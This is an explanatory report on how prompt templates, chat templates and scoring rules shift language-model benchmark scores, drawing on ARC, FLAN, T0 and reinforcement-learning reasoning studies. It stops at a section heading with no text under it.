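# How prompt templates change the measured performance of language models, and whether performance holds on templates a model has not seen

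## How a prompt template enters a benchmark score

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right. Before giving the model a question, an evaluator puts it into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around every question. A template might include the word "Question" and a colon, an instruction to pick one option, letters for the options, and a cue such as "Answer:" at the end. The template does not change what the question means, but the model computes its output from the whole text, including the template. Two evaluators who use different templates can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same questions.

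Researchers disagree about how large these differences are and whether they come from the model or from the rule that converts its output into a score. It is also unclear whether a model does as well with templates written after its training as with those it trained on. The disagreement is easier to follow if we know where a template can affect a score, which we can find by tracing one question from the dataset to the final percentage.

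### One item in four templates

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level. AI2, the research institute behind it, stores each question, or item, as a row of fields: an identifier, the question, the choices (a text and a label for each) and the answer key. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, print an item about the Earth's interior. In ARC's fields, leaving out the identifier, it looks like this:

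```
question:   Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
choices:    A = basalt, B = iron, C = magma, D = quartz
answerKey:  B
```

Here is the item in a template that the following pages call Plain:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Options:
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

Reworded keeps the lettering and changes the words. Its phrasing comes from one of the twelve multiple-choice templates that Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, wrote for their experiments:

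```
Review the available options and select the one you think is correct.
Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Available answers include:
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Response:
```

Dashed has the words of Plain with different punctuation:

```
Question - Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Options -
(A) basalt
(B) iron
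(C) magma
(D) quartz
Answer -
```

And Numbered differs from Plain only in the option labels:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Options:
1. basalt
2. iron
3. magma
4. quartz
Answer:
```

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the tuned model T0, defines a template as a pair of functions. One maps the raw fields to the input text, and the other maps them to the target, the answer the evaluator expects. The target matters in Numbered, for example, because the expected answer is now 2, and a scorer still looking for B would mark every correct reply wrong.

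*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) provides a hand-written grammar for changes like those that separate Plain from Dashed and Numbered. A format in this grammar consists of descriptors ("Question"), separators (a colon, a dash), the spacing between fields and a style for numbering lists. Two formats count as equivalent only if their descriptors use the same words, ignoring capitalization. Because of this strict rule, it is safe to assume that equivalent formats have the same meaning. With Reworded, someone has to judge whether an instruction to select the correct option means the same as "Answer:" alone.

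Many templates are possible even without rewording. *Prompt Formats*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source evaluation program LM Evaluation Harness, describes settings that include the question prefix, the option labels, the separator between options and the answer cue. Four choices for each would give 256 templates.

A model processes text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words and punctuation, and letters that look identical on the page can be different tokens. Gu and colleagues note that most tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. They therefore put a space before each option label, so that the B in the list is the same token as the B after "Answer:".

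### From the prompt to a percentage

Software does the rest. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, each row passes through the template and becomes one or more requests to the model. The model returns either probabilities or text. Filters may tidy that output, for instance by cutting out a letter, and a scorer compares the result with the key and averages over all items. In symbols:

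$$\text{accuracy}(m,t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s\big(m(t(x_i)),\,y_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $t$ the template, $m$ the model, $y_{i,t}$ the answer expected under that template, and $s$ the scoring rule, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who swaps templates changes only $t$ and $y_{i,t}$. The score can change because the model selects a different option, or because it gives the same option in a form that $s$ scores differently.

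ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, has 2,376 test items, so each item accounts for about 0.04 percentage points of the score. But a template applies to every item, so changing it can change the answers to many borderline items at once. If one in twenty of all answers goes from right to wrong, and none goes from wrong to right, the score falls by five percentage points.

### Base models, tuned models and the chat template

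A base model has been trained only to predict text. Studies that compare it with a later version also call it the untuned baseline. Given Plain, a base model continues the text, and "B" is a likely continuation only to the extent that its training data contained text resembling quizzes. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with the desired response. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to rewards for its outputs. The opening line of Reworded resembles text that appeared many times in an instruction-tuned model's training, paired with an answer.

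Evaluators can prompt either kind of model zero-shot, with the item alone, or few-shot, with solved examples before it. Sclar and colleagues build a few-shot prompt by joining an instruction, $n$ solved examples and the item to be answered, all in one format, so the template occurs $n+1$ times. The examples show the model both the task and the expected form of the answer. Template sensitivity measured with few-shot prompts therefore may not carry over to zero-shot prompts.

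A tuned model also needs a chat template, a set of role markers placed around every message. These markers are strings that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. The task template, which comes with the benchmark, goes inside the chat template, which comes with the model, so all of Plain becomes the content of one user message. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, says that if the markers are wrong, the model may echo the user, continue both sides of the conversation or stop in the wrong place.

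LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates* explains that turning on the chat template not only adds markers but also, by default, splits few-shot examples into separate conversation turns and removes the space that normally separates "Answer:" from the answer. This makes it hard to compare a tuned model with its base, which was not trained on the markers. An evaluator can give both models the same string without the template, which is unfamiliar to the tuned model, or give each model its usual input, in which case the input differs as well as the model.

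### Three scoring rules and their errors

Option ranking ignores anything the model might write. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the answer. Where an option $a$ consists of several tokens, their log-probabilities add up:

$$\log P(a\mid x)=\sum_{j}\log p(a_j\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

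Under Plain, the candidates are four single letters. In the cloze form, another common layout, the prompt leaves out the options and stops at "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the words basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Gu and colleagues say that smaller base models need the cloze form, while larger ones can use the lettered form. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, follows their standard by scoring each base model in both forms and keeping the better result, so the layout behind a published score can differ from one model to the next.

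Each additional token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, so longer options tend to score worse. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the usual corrections in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. One divides the sum by the option's length in tokens or bytes. Another subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, for instance after a bare "Answer:". Applying a correction can change whether an answer is marked correct. Suppose the correct answer is iron, and a model gives iron a log-probability of −3.2, basalt −4.2, and magma and quartz much lower values. The model's uncorrected choice is iron, but dividing by the number of characters gives iron −0.80 and basalt −0.70, so its answer becomes basalt and is marked wrong.

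The weakness of option ranking is that probability reflects more than correctness. A common word tends to get a higher probability whether or not it is correct, and so does a label that is likely after a particular cue. The top-ranked letter may also be one the model would hardly ever generate, if it would normally reply with a sentence beginning with "The". The advantage is that every item gets an answer, even from a small base model that cannot write a usable reply. Many commercial services do not release the probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, ranks options for open-weight models and reads the generated text of closed ones, and therefore scores the two groups by different rules.

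To score a reply, the program extracts an answer using fixed rules and compares it with the key. One pattern in LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* extracts the word after "The answer is". For the item about the Earth's core, it correctly extracts "B" from "The answer is B". But it extracts "iron" from "The answer is iron", which doesn't match the letter B, and nothing from "It's B". Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), marks a reply incorrect if it lacks the required pattern, according to UK AISI's *Scorers*. Looser rules can accept wrong answers. For example, a search for the word "iron" anywhere in the reply would accept "not iron but magma".

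The template directly affects these errors, because it may or may not specify the form of the reply. The template in EvalScope's *ARC*, a page from the manual of another evaluation program, restricts the whole reply to the word ANSWER, a colon and a letter. Reworded has no such restriction, so replies to it can take many more forms. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, readers can hardly tell whether a model got the answer wrong or only the format.

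A model judge is a second language model that receives the question, the key and the reply and decides whether the reply agrees with the key. It can accept "iron", "B" or "It's B". Hua and colleagues instruct their judge to disregard any explanation and not to answer the question itself, since a judge that works out its own answer may grade against that instead of the key. A judge can still pass a near miss or fail a correct answer with unusual phrasing. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes some less obvious failures. Grades for borderline answers can change from run to run, since the default settings often include randomness. A reply may contain text that imitates the grading form and influences the verdict. If the verdict is unreadable, the item is left out of the average. These failures reflect what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem, which is that the best automatic tools for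 telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the same kind of model as the one being tested.

Terminology varies between papers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses "answer matching" for a procedure in which a model compares a free reply with a reference answer, which is a model judge in this report's terms.

### Measures of template spread

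Template spread is the general name for how far scores differ across templates, and several statistics compete to express it. Take three invented models, X, Y and Z, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model | Plain | Reworded | Dashed | Numbered | Mean | Range | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 66 | 74 | 62 | 68 | 12 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Y | 65 | 67 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
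| Z | 63 | 44 | 65 | 64 | 59 | 21 | 8.7 | 6 |

The range is the highest score minus the lowest, so for X it is 74 − 62 = 12. Sclar and colleagues call this the "spread". It depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring templates, and adding templates can widen it but never narrow it.

Hua and colleagues report the standard deviation, which uses all the scores. X's scores differ from their mean by 2, −2, 6 and −6 points. The squares of these differences average 20, so the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 points. Some software divides the sum of squares by one less than the number of templates. With only four templates, the difference is large enough to matter, and Z's standard deviation rises from 8.7 to 10.0.

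The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *Multitask Prompted Training* reports it together with the median. With four scores, the two percentiles fall between data points, and linear interpolation puts them at 65 and 71 for X, which gives an interquartile range of 6. Z also has an interquartile range of 6, because the measure is largely unaffected by Z's collapse under Reworded. Two papers could therefore report spreads of 21 and 6 points for the same model.

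Small spreads, such as Y's two-point range, might not recur on fresh questions. At 66% accuracy on the 1,172 test items of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the standard error from the choice of items alone is about 1.4 points.

Whether templates change the order of the models is a separate matter, since all the models could fall together and keep their places. Rank correlation measures this. For two templates and $K$ models without ties, Spearman's formula is

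$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the ranks of model $k$ under the two templates. Plain and Dashed both give the order X, Y, Z, hence $\rho=1$. Reworded swaps X and Y; the squared differences sum to 2, and $\rho$ between Plain and Reworded is 0.5. Numbered gives the order Y, Z, X, which differs from Plain by squares of 4, 1 and 1, so $\rho=-0.5$. The mean over all six pairs of templates is 0.25. Y hardly moves in the table and still alternates between first and second place, because X moves past it. With three models $\rho$ can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and averages over so few models are coarse.

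### New tasks and new templates

A model can meet something new in two respects. The task may be of a type that its developers left out of training, a held-out task. Or the template may be one that was not among those used in training, an unseen template. The two can vary independently:

| | Seen template | Unseen template |
|---|---|---|
| **Task in training** | New items of a familiar task, in familiar wording | A familiar task in new wording |
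| **Held-out task** | A new task in wording from training | A new task in new wording |

A model can be tested on a held-out task using a template it saw in training, because some instructions are general enough to fit more than one task. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, took instructions from the training collections, such as one to pick a category for a text, and reused them on benchmark tasks. They also had graduate students in language processing write new instructions for the benchmarks. Comparing the two sets keeps the task fixed and varies whether the model has trained on the wording.

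Testing a model on held-out tasks does not replace comparing its scores on seen and unseen templates. *Multitask Prompted Training* compares T0 with its untuned baseline on held-out tasks. A gain there shows that tuning helps with new tasks, but not how much the tuned model's score depends on the template. Suppose a base model scores 40% on a held-out task with either kind of template, and a tuned version scores 65% with a seen template and 55% with an unseen one. Tuning has raised the score by at least 15 points with either template, but the tuned model's score still differs by 10 points between them, which an evaluator using only one template would miss.

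The templates for a held-out task may also be less new to the model than the task itself. All of T0's templates, except those for one outside benchmark, come from a single pool written by 36 contributors under common guidelines. The templates for a held-out dataset can be absent from training and still resemble the training templates in style, so "unseen" is a matter of degree. Outsiders can tell which templates were used in tuning only if the developer has published the tuning data. Even then, the web text used to train the base model may contain quizzes laid out much like Plain.

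## Tuned models compared with their untuned bases

Scoring a tuned model and its base on the same templates would show whether tuning raises the scores, narrows their spread across templates, or both. Few published comparisons do this. Developers mostly want to show that the tuned model scores higher, and they often give the base model a different prompt, or only one prompt when the tuned model gets ten. The evaluations of FLAN and T0, two instruction-tuned models from 2021, differ in how the base model was prompted. The same problem returned in 2025 with models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, where the apparent benefit of training depends largely on the prompt given to the base model.

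### FLAN and a base model on borrowed prompts

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built FLAN by tuning LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on 62 datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. Each training example appeared in one template, picked at random. The team sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, for each cluster they tested, trained a separate model on data that excluded it. FLAN had therefore seen neither the test tasks nor their templates, although the same team had written those templates in the same manner as the training ones.

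Each dataset has two FLAN scores. The first is the mean over its templates, which estimates what a user with a typical instruction would get. For the second, the team chose the template that did best on development data (labelled items set aside for such choices) and reported its score on the test items. The second score is the basis for the headline result that FLAN outperforms zero-shot GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020, on 20 of 25 datasets.

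The choice between the two scores can matter a great deal. On CB, a small test of natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), FLAN's mean is 64.1% and its selected template scores 83.9%. On WNLI, another inference test, the figures are 61.0% and 74.6%. The scores hardly differ for French-to-English translation, at 35.5 and 35.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

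Comparing FLAN's score on a selected template with GPT-3's score may still be fair. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper on T0, suggests that GPT-3's published scores also come from the best prompt its developers found by hand on validation data. The comparison between FLAN and its own base, LaMDA-PT, is harder to defend. Wei and colleagues ran LaMDA-PT on GPT-3's prompts because they considered an untuned model unsuited to natural instructions. OpenAI had optimized those prompts for GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues did not adapt them. LaMDA-PT has only one zero-shot score per dataset, so FLAN's results cannot show whether tuning narrowed the spread across templates.

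The few-shot results suggest that zero-shot prompts held the base model back on some tasks. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0% zero-shot, about chance. With five solved examples in the prompt it scored 92.3%, close to FLAN's zero-shot mean of 92.6%. On one version of TriviaQA, the base model went from 18.4% to 55.1% with ten examples, while FLAN scored 55.0% with none. On these tasks, the base model could evidently do most of what FLAN did once its prompt showed what kind of answer to give. But examples did not help the base model on the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test. It scored 39.6% without them and 39.0% with them, while FLAN scored 47.7%.

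FLAN's own template spread is in the paper's appendix, as standard deviations across templates. A selection, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

| Dataset | Zero-shot mean | Standard deviation | Few-shot mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 64.1 | 14.7 | 82.6 | 4.4 |
| WNLI | 61.0 | 10.6 | 55.4 | 11.0 |
| RTE | 78.3 | 7.9 | 79.9 | 6.9 |
| SNLI | 43.0 | 7.4 | 62.3 | 2.4 |
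| PAWS | 61.5 | 6.5 | 66.2 | 0.9 |
| COPA | 90.6 | 2.0 | 88.5 | 3.8 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 47.7 | 1.4 | 44.2 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.7 | 1.4 | 63.7 | 0.6 |
| Yelp | 97.8 | 0.2 | 97.9 | 0.1 |

FLAN's sensitivity to templates varies widely between tests, with zero-shot standard deviations from 0.2 to 14.7 points. The largest are on inference and paraphrase tests. CB overstates this sensitivity because it has only 56 items, each worth 1.8 points. Yelp, a set of business reviews, understates it because a model that gets 98% right has almost no room to vary.

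Wei and colleagues report that adding solved examples to the test prompt reduced the standard deviation in every task cluster, which they interpret as reduced sensitivity to prompt wording. The cluster averages support this, but the table shows exceptions in WNLI, COPA and ANLI, and RTE improves by only one point. The few-shot version of FLAN also had examples in its training prompts, so the smaller spread may come partly from training.

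### T0 and its base on identical prompts

T0's developers avoided the problem with borrowed prompts by testing T0 and its base model on the same prompts, which covered eleven datasets from four held-out types of task. The base model was T5+LM, with 11 billion parameters, and T0 is the same network after tuning on prompted datasets. To score both models, they ranked the answer options without correcting for length, then took the median over all of each dataset's prompts, without selecting among them.

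T0's median is higher than its untuned base's on all eleven datasets. On RTE, an inference test with two possible answers, T0's median is 81.23% and the base's is 51.81%. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the medians are 94.71% and 48.85%. The average of the eleven medians rises from 43.2% for the base to 62.5% for T0. Both models were tested with the same prompts and scoring rule, so tuning accounts for the difference on these prompts.

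However, T0 had trained on about eight prompts per dataset from the same pool of contributors who wrote the test prompts, while T5+LM had trained on none. The comparison therefore measures the effect of tuning for someone who writes prompts as those contributors did. For this reason, Sun and colleagues later tested T0 and Flan-T5 on newly written instructions.

T0's score can also drop when a template does not suit the task. Its median was only 33.65% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Although T0 had been tuned on instructions, its score rose to 57.93% when its developers removed them from the template and left only a passage to complete. The same change made little difference on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. FLAN's developers had already noticed that instructions are largely redundant when the task is essentially to finish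 a text, and FLAN beat its base on only three of seven such tasks.

### Why a small spread can mean a model is guessing

GPT-3's developers had published only one prompt per dataset, so *Multitask Prompted Training* ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten prompts used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the one that was identical to the published prompt, below the published 63.5%. OpenAI did not disclose which model its paid service was running, so the gap may be due to a difference in models. The other nine prompts gave a median of 52.96% and an interquartile range of 1.28 points. T0 had a median of 81.23% and a mean of 80.83% on the same dataset. The paper shows T0's interquartile range in a chart but doesn't give the number. FLAN's standard deviation on RTE, with its own templates, was 7.9 points.

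Judged by spread alone, GPT-3 on those nine prompts would be a remarkably stable model. But guessing gives 50% on RTE, and GPT-3 was barely above that. A model at chance has little room to vary, which statisticians call a floor effect. Suppose that under template $t$ a model can work out a fraction $q_t$ of the items and guesses the rest among $c$ options. Its expected accuracy is

$$A_t = q_t + \frac{1-q_t}{c}$$

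If a model can't do the task under any template, $q_t$ is always zero and its accuracy is always $1/c$, or 50% on RTE. If a tuned model works out 40% of the items under its worst template and 80% under its best, and guesses the rest, its accuracy ranges from 70% to 90%. The tuned model is more accurate under every template, even though its accuracy varies by 20 points and the guessing model's doesn't vary.

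GPT-3's interquartile range on RTE is smaller than random guessing would produce. RTE has 277 items, so independent guesses would give a standard deviation of about 3 points across templates and an interquartile range of about 4. GPT-3 may have given nearly the same answer to every item. Its scores would then vary less, because they would stay close to the percentage of items for which that answer is correct.

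T0's developers cautiously conclude that T0 could be more robust to wording than GPT-3. This is reasonable if robustness means scoring well with most prompts, but the interquartile ranges do not support it. The T0 experiment has the cleaner design of the two, and it shows convincingly that tuning raised the typical score. It can hardly show whether tuning narrowed the spread across templates, because the median score of the base model, T5+LM, is within five points of guessing on ten of the eleven datasets, which leaves little room for a poor template to lower it.

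Comparing a tuned model with its base would be more informative if the base model could already do the task. Sclar and colleagues, for example, compared Falcon with Falcon-Instruct while changing only the prompt formatting.

### Training on more templates

If a model becomes less sensitive by seeing many wordings, then training on more templates per dataset should help. Both teams tested this and got different answers. T0's developers trained versions of the model that differed in the average number of prompts per dataset, with the same number of training steps. The last two columns count datasets, out of eleven, relative to the row above:

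| Prompts per dataset | Average of the eleven medians | Median rose | Interquartile range fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (T5+LM) | 43.2 | – | – |
| 1 | 57.3 | 10 | no consistent change |
| 5.7 | 60.0 | 8 | 7 |
| 8.03 (T0) | 62.5 | 9 | 8 |

The first prompt brings most of the gain, about 14 points. The later steps add less, but going from one prompt to 8.03 raises the median on all eleven datasets. (The count of nine in the last row comes from the paper, but the paper's table of medians shows eight.) The last step adds new tasks as well as more wordings, because the additional prompts ask for something other than the dataset's original task, such as writing a question to fit an answer.

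The evidence on spread is weaker, and suggests that the extra prompts narrow it without establishing that they do. If the prompts had no effect and each interquartile range were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be a 27% chance of at least seven of the eleven falling and an 11% chance of at least eight falling. Three of the eleven datasets are also rounds of ANLI, so their results are not fully independent.

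Training on more datasets did not reliably narrow the spread across prompts. T0's developers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and tested each model on the same five held-out datasets. The interquartile range fell on one of the five at the first step and on two at the second. They explain that some ANLI prompts always did badly, so improvement on the others widened the range. They also write that the median rose on all five datasets at both steps, but their appendix shows it falling on RTE from 81.23% to 64.98% at the first step, then rising to 84.84% at the second. A change that large on one dataset is a reason for caution about the other results in these comparisons, each of which uses a single trained model per setting.

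Wei and colleagues tuned models with 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset and tested them on three held-out clusters. Using four datasets per training cluster instead of one raised average performance by almost 10%. The number of templates had a negligible effect with one dataset per cluster and none with four. They found this striking because they had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to any one. They tentatively suggest that such large models do not easily overfit to a single task.

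T0's developers suggest another reason: their prompts were more varied in length and style. One is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora, who can merge duplicate questions and asks whether to merge a given pair. FLAN's developers acknowledge that their instructions were typically a single short sentence, and ten paraphrases of one sentence may teach a model little more than the first. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by training one model on both sets of prompts. T0 and FLAN also differ in size, architecture and training data.

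The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. The step in T0's experiment most like FLAN's is from 1 to 5.7 prompts, where the added prompts still ask for the original task. This step raises the average median by 2.7 points, or by only 1.6 without CB, which has 56 items. An effect of that size might well look negligible in another experiment. FLAN's ablation measured average performance, so it doesn't show whether more templates would have reduced the spread.

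A different FLAN experiment suggests that it matters more whether the training inputs contain instructions at all. Wei and colleagues tuned one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs preceded only by the name of the task and dataset. When tested with ordinary instructions, the two versions averaged 37.3 and 46.6 over four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. The version trained on names scored higher with names than with instructions on inference (60.2 against 52.8), largely because of CB, but lower on closed-book questions (40.8 against 44.8).

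The two teams also got different results with small models. In Wei and colleagues' tests, tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, while *Multitask Prompted Training* reports gains with a 3-billion-parameter model. To explain the difference, T0's developers point to the variety of their prompts and to their base model's initial training, in which it filled in missing words instead of continuing text.

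### Reasoning models and the missing template

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses problems whose answers a program can check. The program gives the model's solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. After DeepSeek showed in 2025 that this could work directly on a base model, many groups reported large gains over their base models. The size of such a gain depends on the base model's score before training, which can depend on the prompt the group chose, since a base model has no official prompt.

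Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the prompt affects the performance of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of base models from Alibaba, using five mathematics benchmarks and four kinds of prompt. The R1 template, from DeepSeek, describes a conversation in which an assistant writes its reasoning and then its answer in marked sections. The Qwen-Math template has chat markers and tells the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The third prompt contained four solved examples, and the fourth was the question alone, with no template.

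They also trained versions of the models by reinforcement learning. These averaged 42.1% (1.5 billion parameters) and 51.4% (7 billion). Subtracting each base score gives the gain that a reader would see with that baseline, in percentage points:

| Prompt for the base model | 1.5B base | Apparent gain | 7B base | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
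| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 17.9 | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 9.0 | 38.2 | 13.2 |

The trained 7B model is the same in every row, but its apparent gain over the base model varies almost fourfold. On the MATH500 benchmark, the base model got none of the 500 problems right with the R1 template and 69.0% right with no template. Its replies with the R1 template were probably not usable answers, and the zero is not a measure of its ability in mathematics.

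Even the smallest gain needs some care. About a third of the 13.2 points comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the trained model solved 13 and the base model about 6. (The published table has 0.2 for the base model there, but the average of 38.2 is right only if this means 20%.)

Liu and colleagues suspect that the training data explains this. Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs in the training data for Qwen2.5-Math, and if each question was followed directly by its answer, a bare question would be the prompt most like what the model was trained on. Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer a question, instead of just continuing the text, with the R1 template than without it. Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without any template.

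They then trained the 1.5B model from three starting points: the R1 template (7.9%), the Qwen-Math template (24.2%) and no template (33.1%). With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs ended at around 40%, so the run with the lowest starting score improved by far the most. They think the template first destroys an ability that training then rebuilds.

The choice of training questions mattered most with the R1 template, which suited the model poorly. With that template, training on a narrow set of questions levelled off at a lower score. With the Qwen-Math template, training on grade-school problems much easier than the test gave the best final result. Liu and colleagues infer that this training reinforced correct reasoning the model was already capable of, since such easy problems could hardly have taught it anything new about the harder ones.

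Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including one that reported gains from random rewards and another that used a single training example. In most of them, the base model's score was well below the one published by Qwen's developers or obtained in a standardized evaluation, so the actual improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model does when properly evaluated. The causes of the low baselines included prompt format, answer extraction rules and sampling settings, all of which can be corrected without training.

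*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that tuned models and their bases are often tested with different budgets, and that training can make a model answer confidently where it used to abstain. The budget alone can affect scores as much as a template does. In Liu and colleagues' results, a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek's long solutions averages 28.5% with a limit of 3,000 output tokens and 54.7% with a limit of 8,000.

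### One shared template, or the best for each model

Researchers agree that a careless baseline is misleading, but not on what a careful one would be. Write $A(m,t)$ for the accuracy of model $m$ under template $t$. The gain from training could be either of these:

$$G_{\text{same}}(t)=A(\text{tuned},t)-A(\text{base},t)$$

$$G_{\text{best}}=\max_t A(\text{tuned},t)-\max_t A(\text{base},t)$$

Comparing a tuned model with its base on the same template keeps the input fixed, while comparing it with the base on the base's best template measures what training adds beyond a better prompt. Liu and colleagues trained their 7B model with the Qwen-Math template, so its gain of 24.9 points is close to the first kind of comparison. The gain of 13.2 points is closer to the second.

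Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for a shared template. They gave the base and trained models the same zero-shot prompt, either the one used in training or the benchmark's default. They left out solved examples, which are common practice for base models, because the examples might affect the reasoning. An obvious objection is that the training prompt favors the trained model, which was trained on it, while the base model often responds to it with badly formatted text or nonsense.

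Their measure goes some way towards meeting this objection. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled replies is correct. If each reply succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models scored higher when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models scored higher when it was large. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. The researchers conclude that training made correct solutions more likely without adding new ones. The template was chosen for the trained models, so the objection that an unsuitable template lowers base models' scores does not weaken this result. The objection does apply to the trained models' lead at $k=1$, the score that most papers report. For example, if a template cut a base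 model's chance of a correct, readable reply from 20% to 2%, its score with one attempt would fall to a tenth of what it was, but with 128 attempts it would still solve the problem 92% of the time.

The strongest evidence for giving each model its best prompt comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They kept the prompt the same and fixed only the first two tokens of the base model's reply. Starting Olmo-3-7B's reply with a token made up of a period and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting Qwen3-14B's reply with "Alright" and a comma raised its score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

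An opening supplied by the evaluator works like a cue such as "Answer:" at the end of a template. Wang and colleagues chose from 20 likely openings using 30 training problems and no answer key. They took the opening whose sampled answers agreed most and used it for every benchmark, which makes it less likely that it worked by luck. Longer replies don't explain the improvement on their own, because some openings led to replies twice as long as the chosen one did but scored below the base model with no fixed opening. The method left Qwen3-14B's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval roughly unchanged.

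Training seems to have a similar effect. It raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B begins with this opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the base and trained models differed most in their first two tokens. After those tokens, the two models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. Much of the measured gain therefore came from the trained model producing an opening that a better template would have supplied. This part of the gain is still useful to people who will never search for an opening, but it did not come from learning new mathematics.

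Whether a phrase works as a cue depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a portion of Olmo's training data, adding "Think duck duck goose" to the template gave a score of 17% on MATH-500, compared with 6% without the replacement. "Think step by step" gave 15%. A tuned model has been trained on data that its base has not, so no template is neutral between the two.

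Tuned models may keep some of their advantage on hard problems even when the base model is prompted and sampled well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the results of reinforcement learning without training, by changing how it sampled replies from the base model. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which gave all its methods the same prompt, found that this kind of sampling did not consistently recover the gain on AIME problems. In one of its examples, the base model misses an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checks for it. Which prompt gives the base model a fair test is again a matter of judgement.

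Picking each model's best template also biases the comparison. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the error is larger for the model whose scores vary more. The templates therefore have to be chosen on separate data, as was done for FLAN's selected templates and for Wang and colleagues' openings.

Reporting results under several templates avoids having to choose one. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compares its model with competing ones under two templates and with no template, because users may not write carefully designed prompts. Its model leads in all three cases.

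*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a base model, found that the quality and length of solved examples could substantially change base models' scores. For standard benchmarks, its developers therefore chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several models. For harder problems, they used pass@k with many attempts and dropped the examples, which can limit how long a model reasons. A prompt that suits several models is a sensible choice for comparing base models, but it can still work badly for one of them, as the R1 template did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

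## Experiments that change only the formatting

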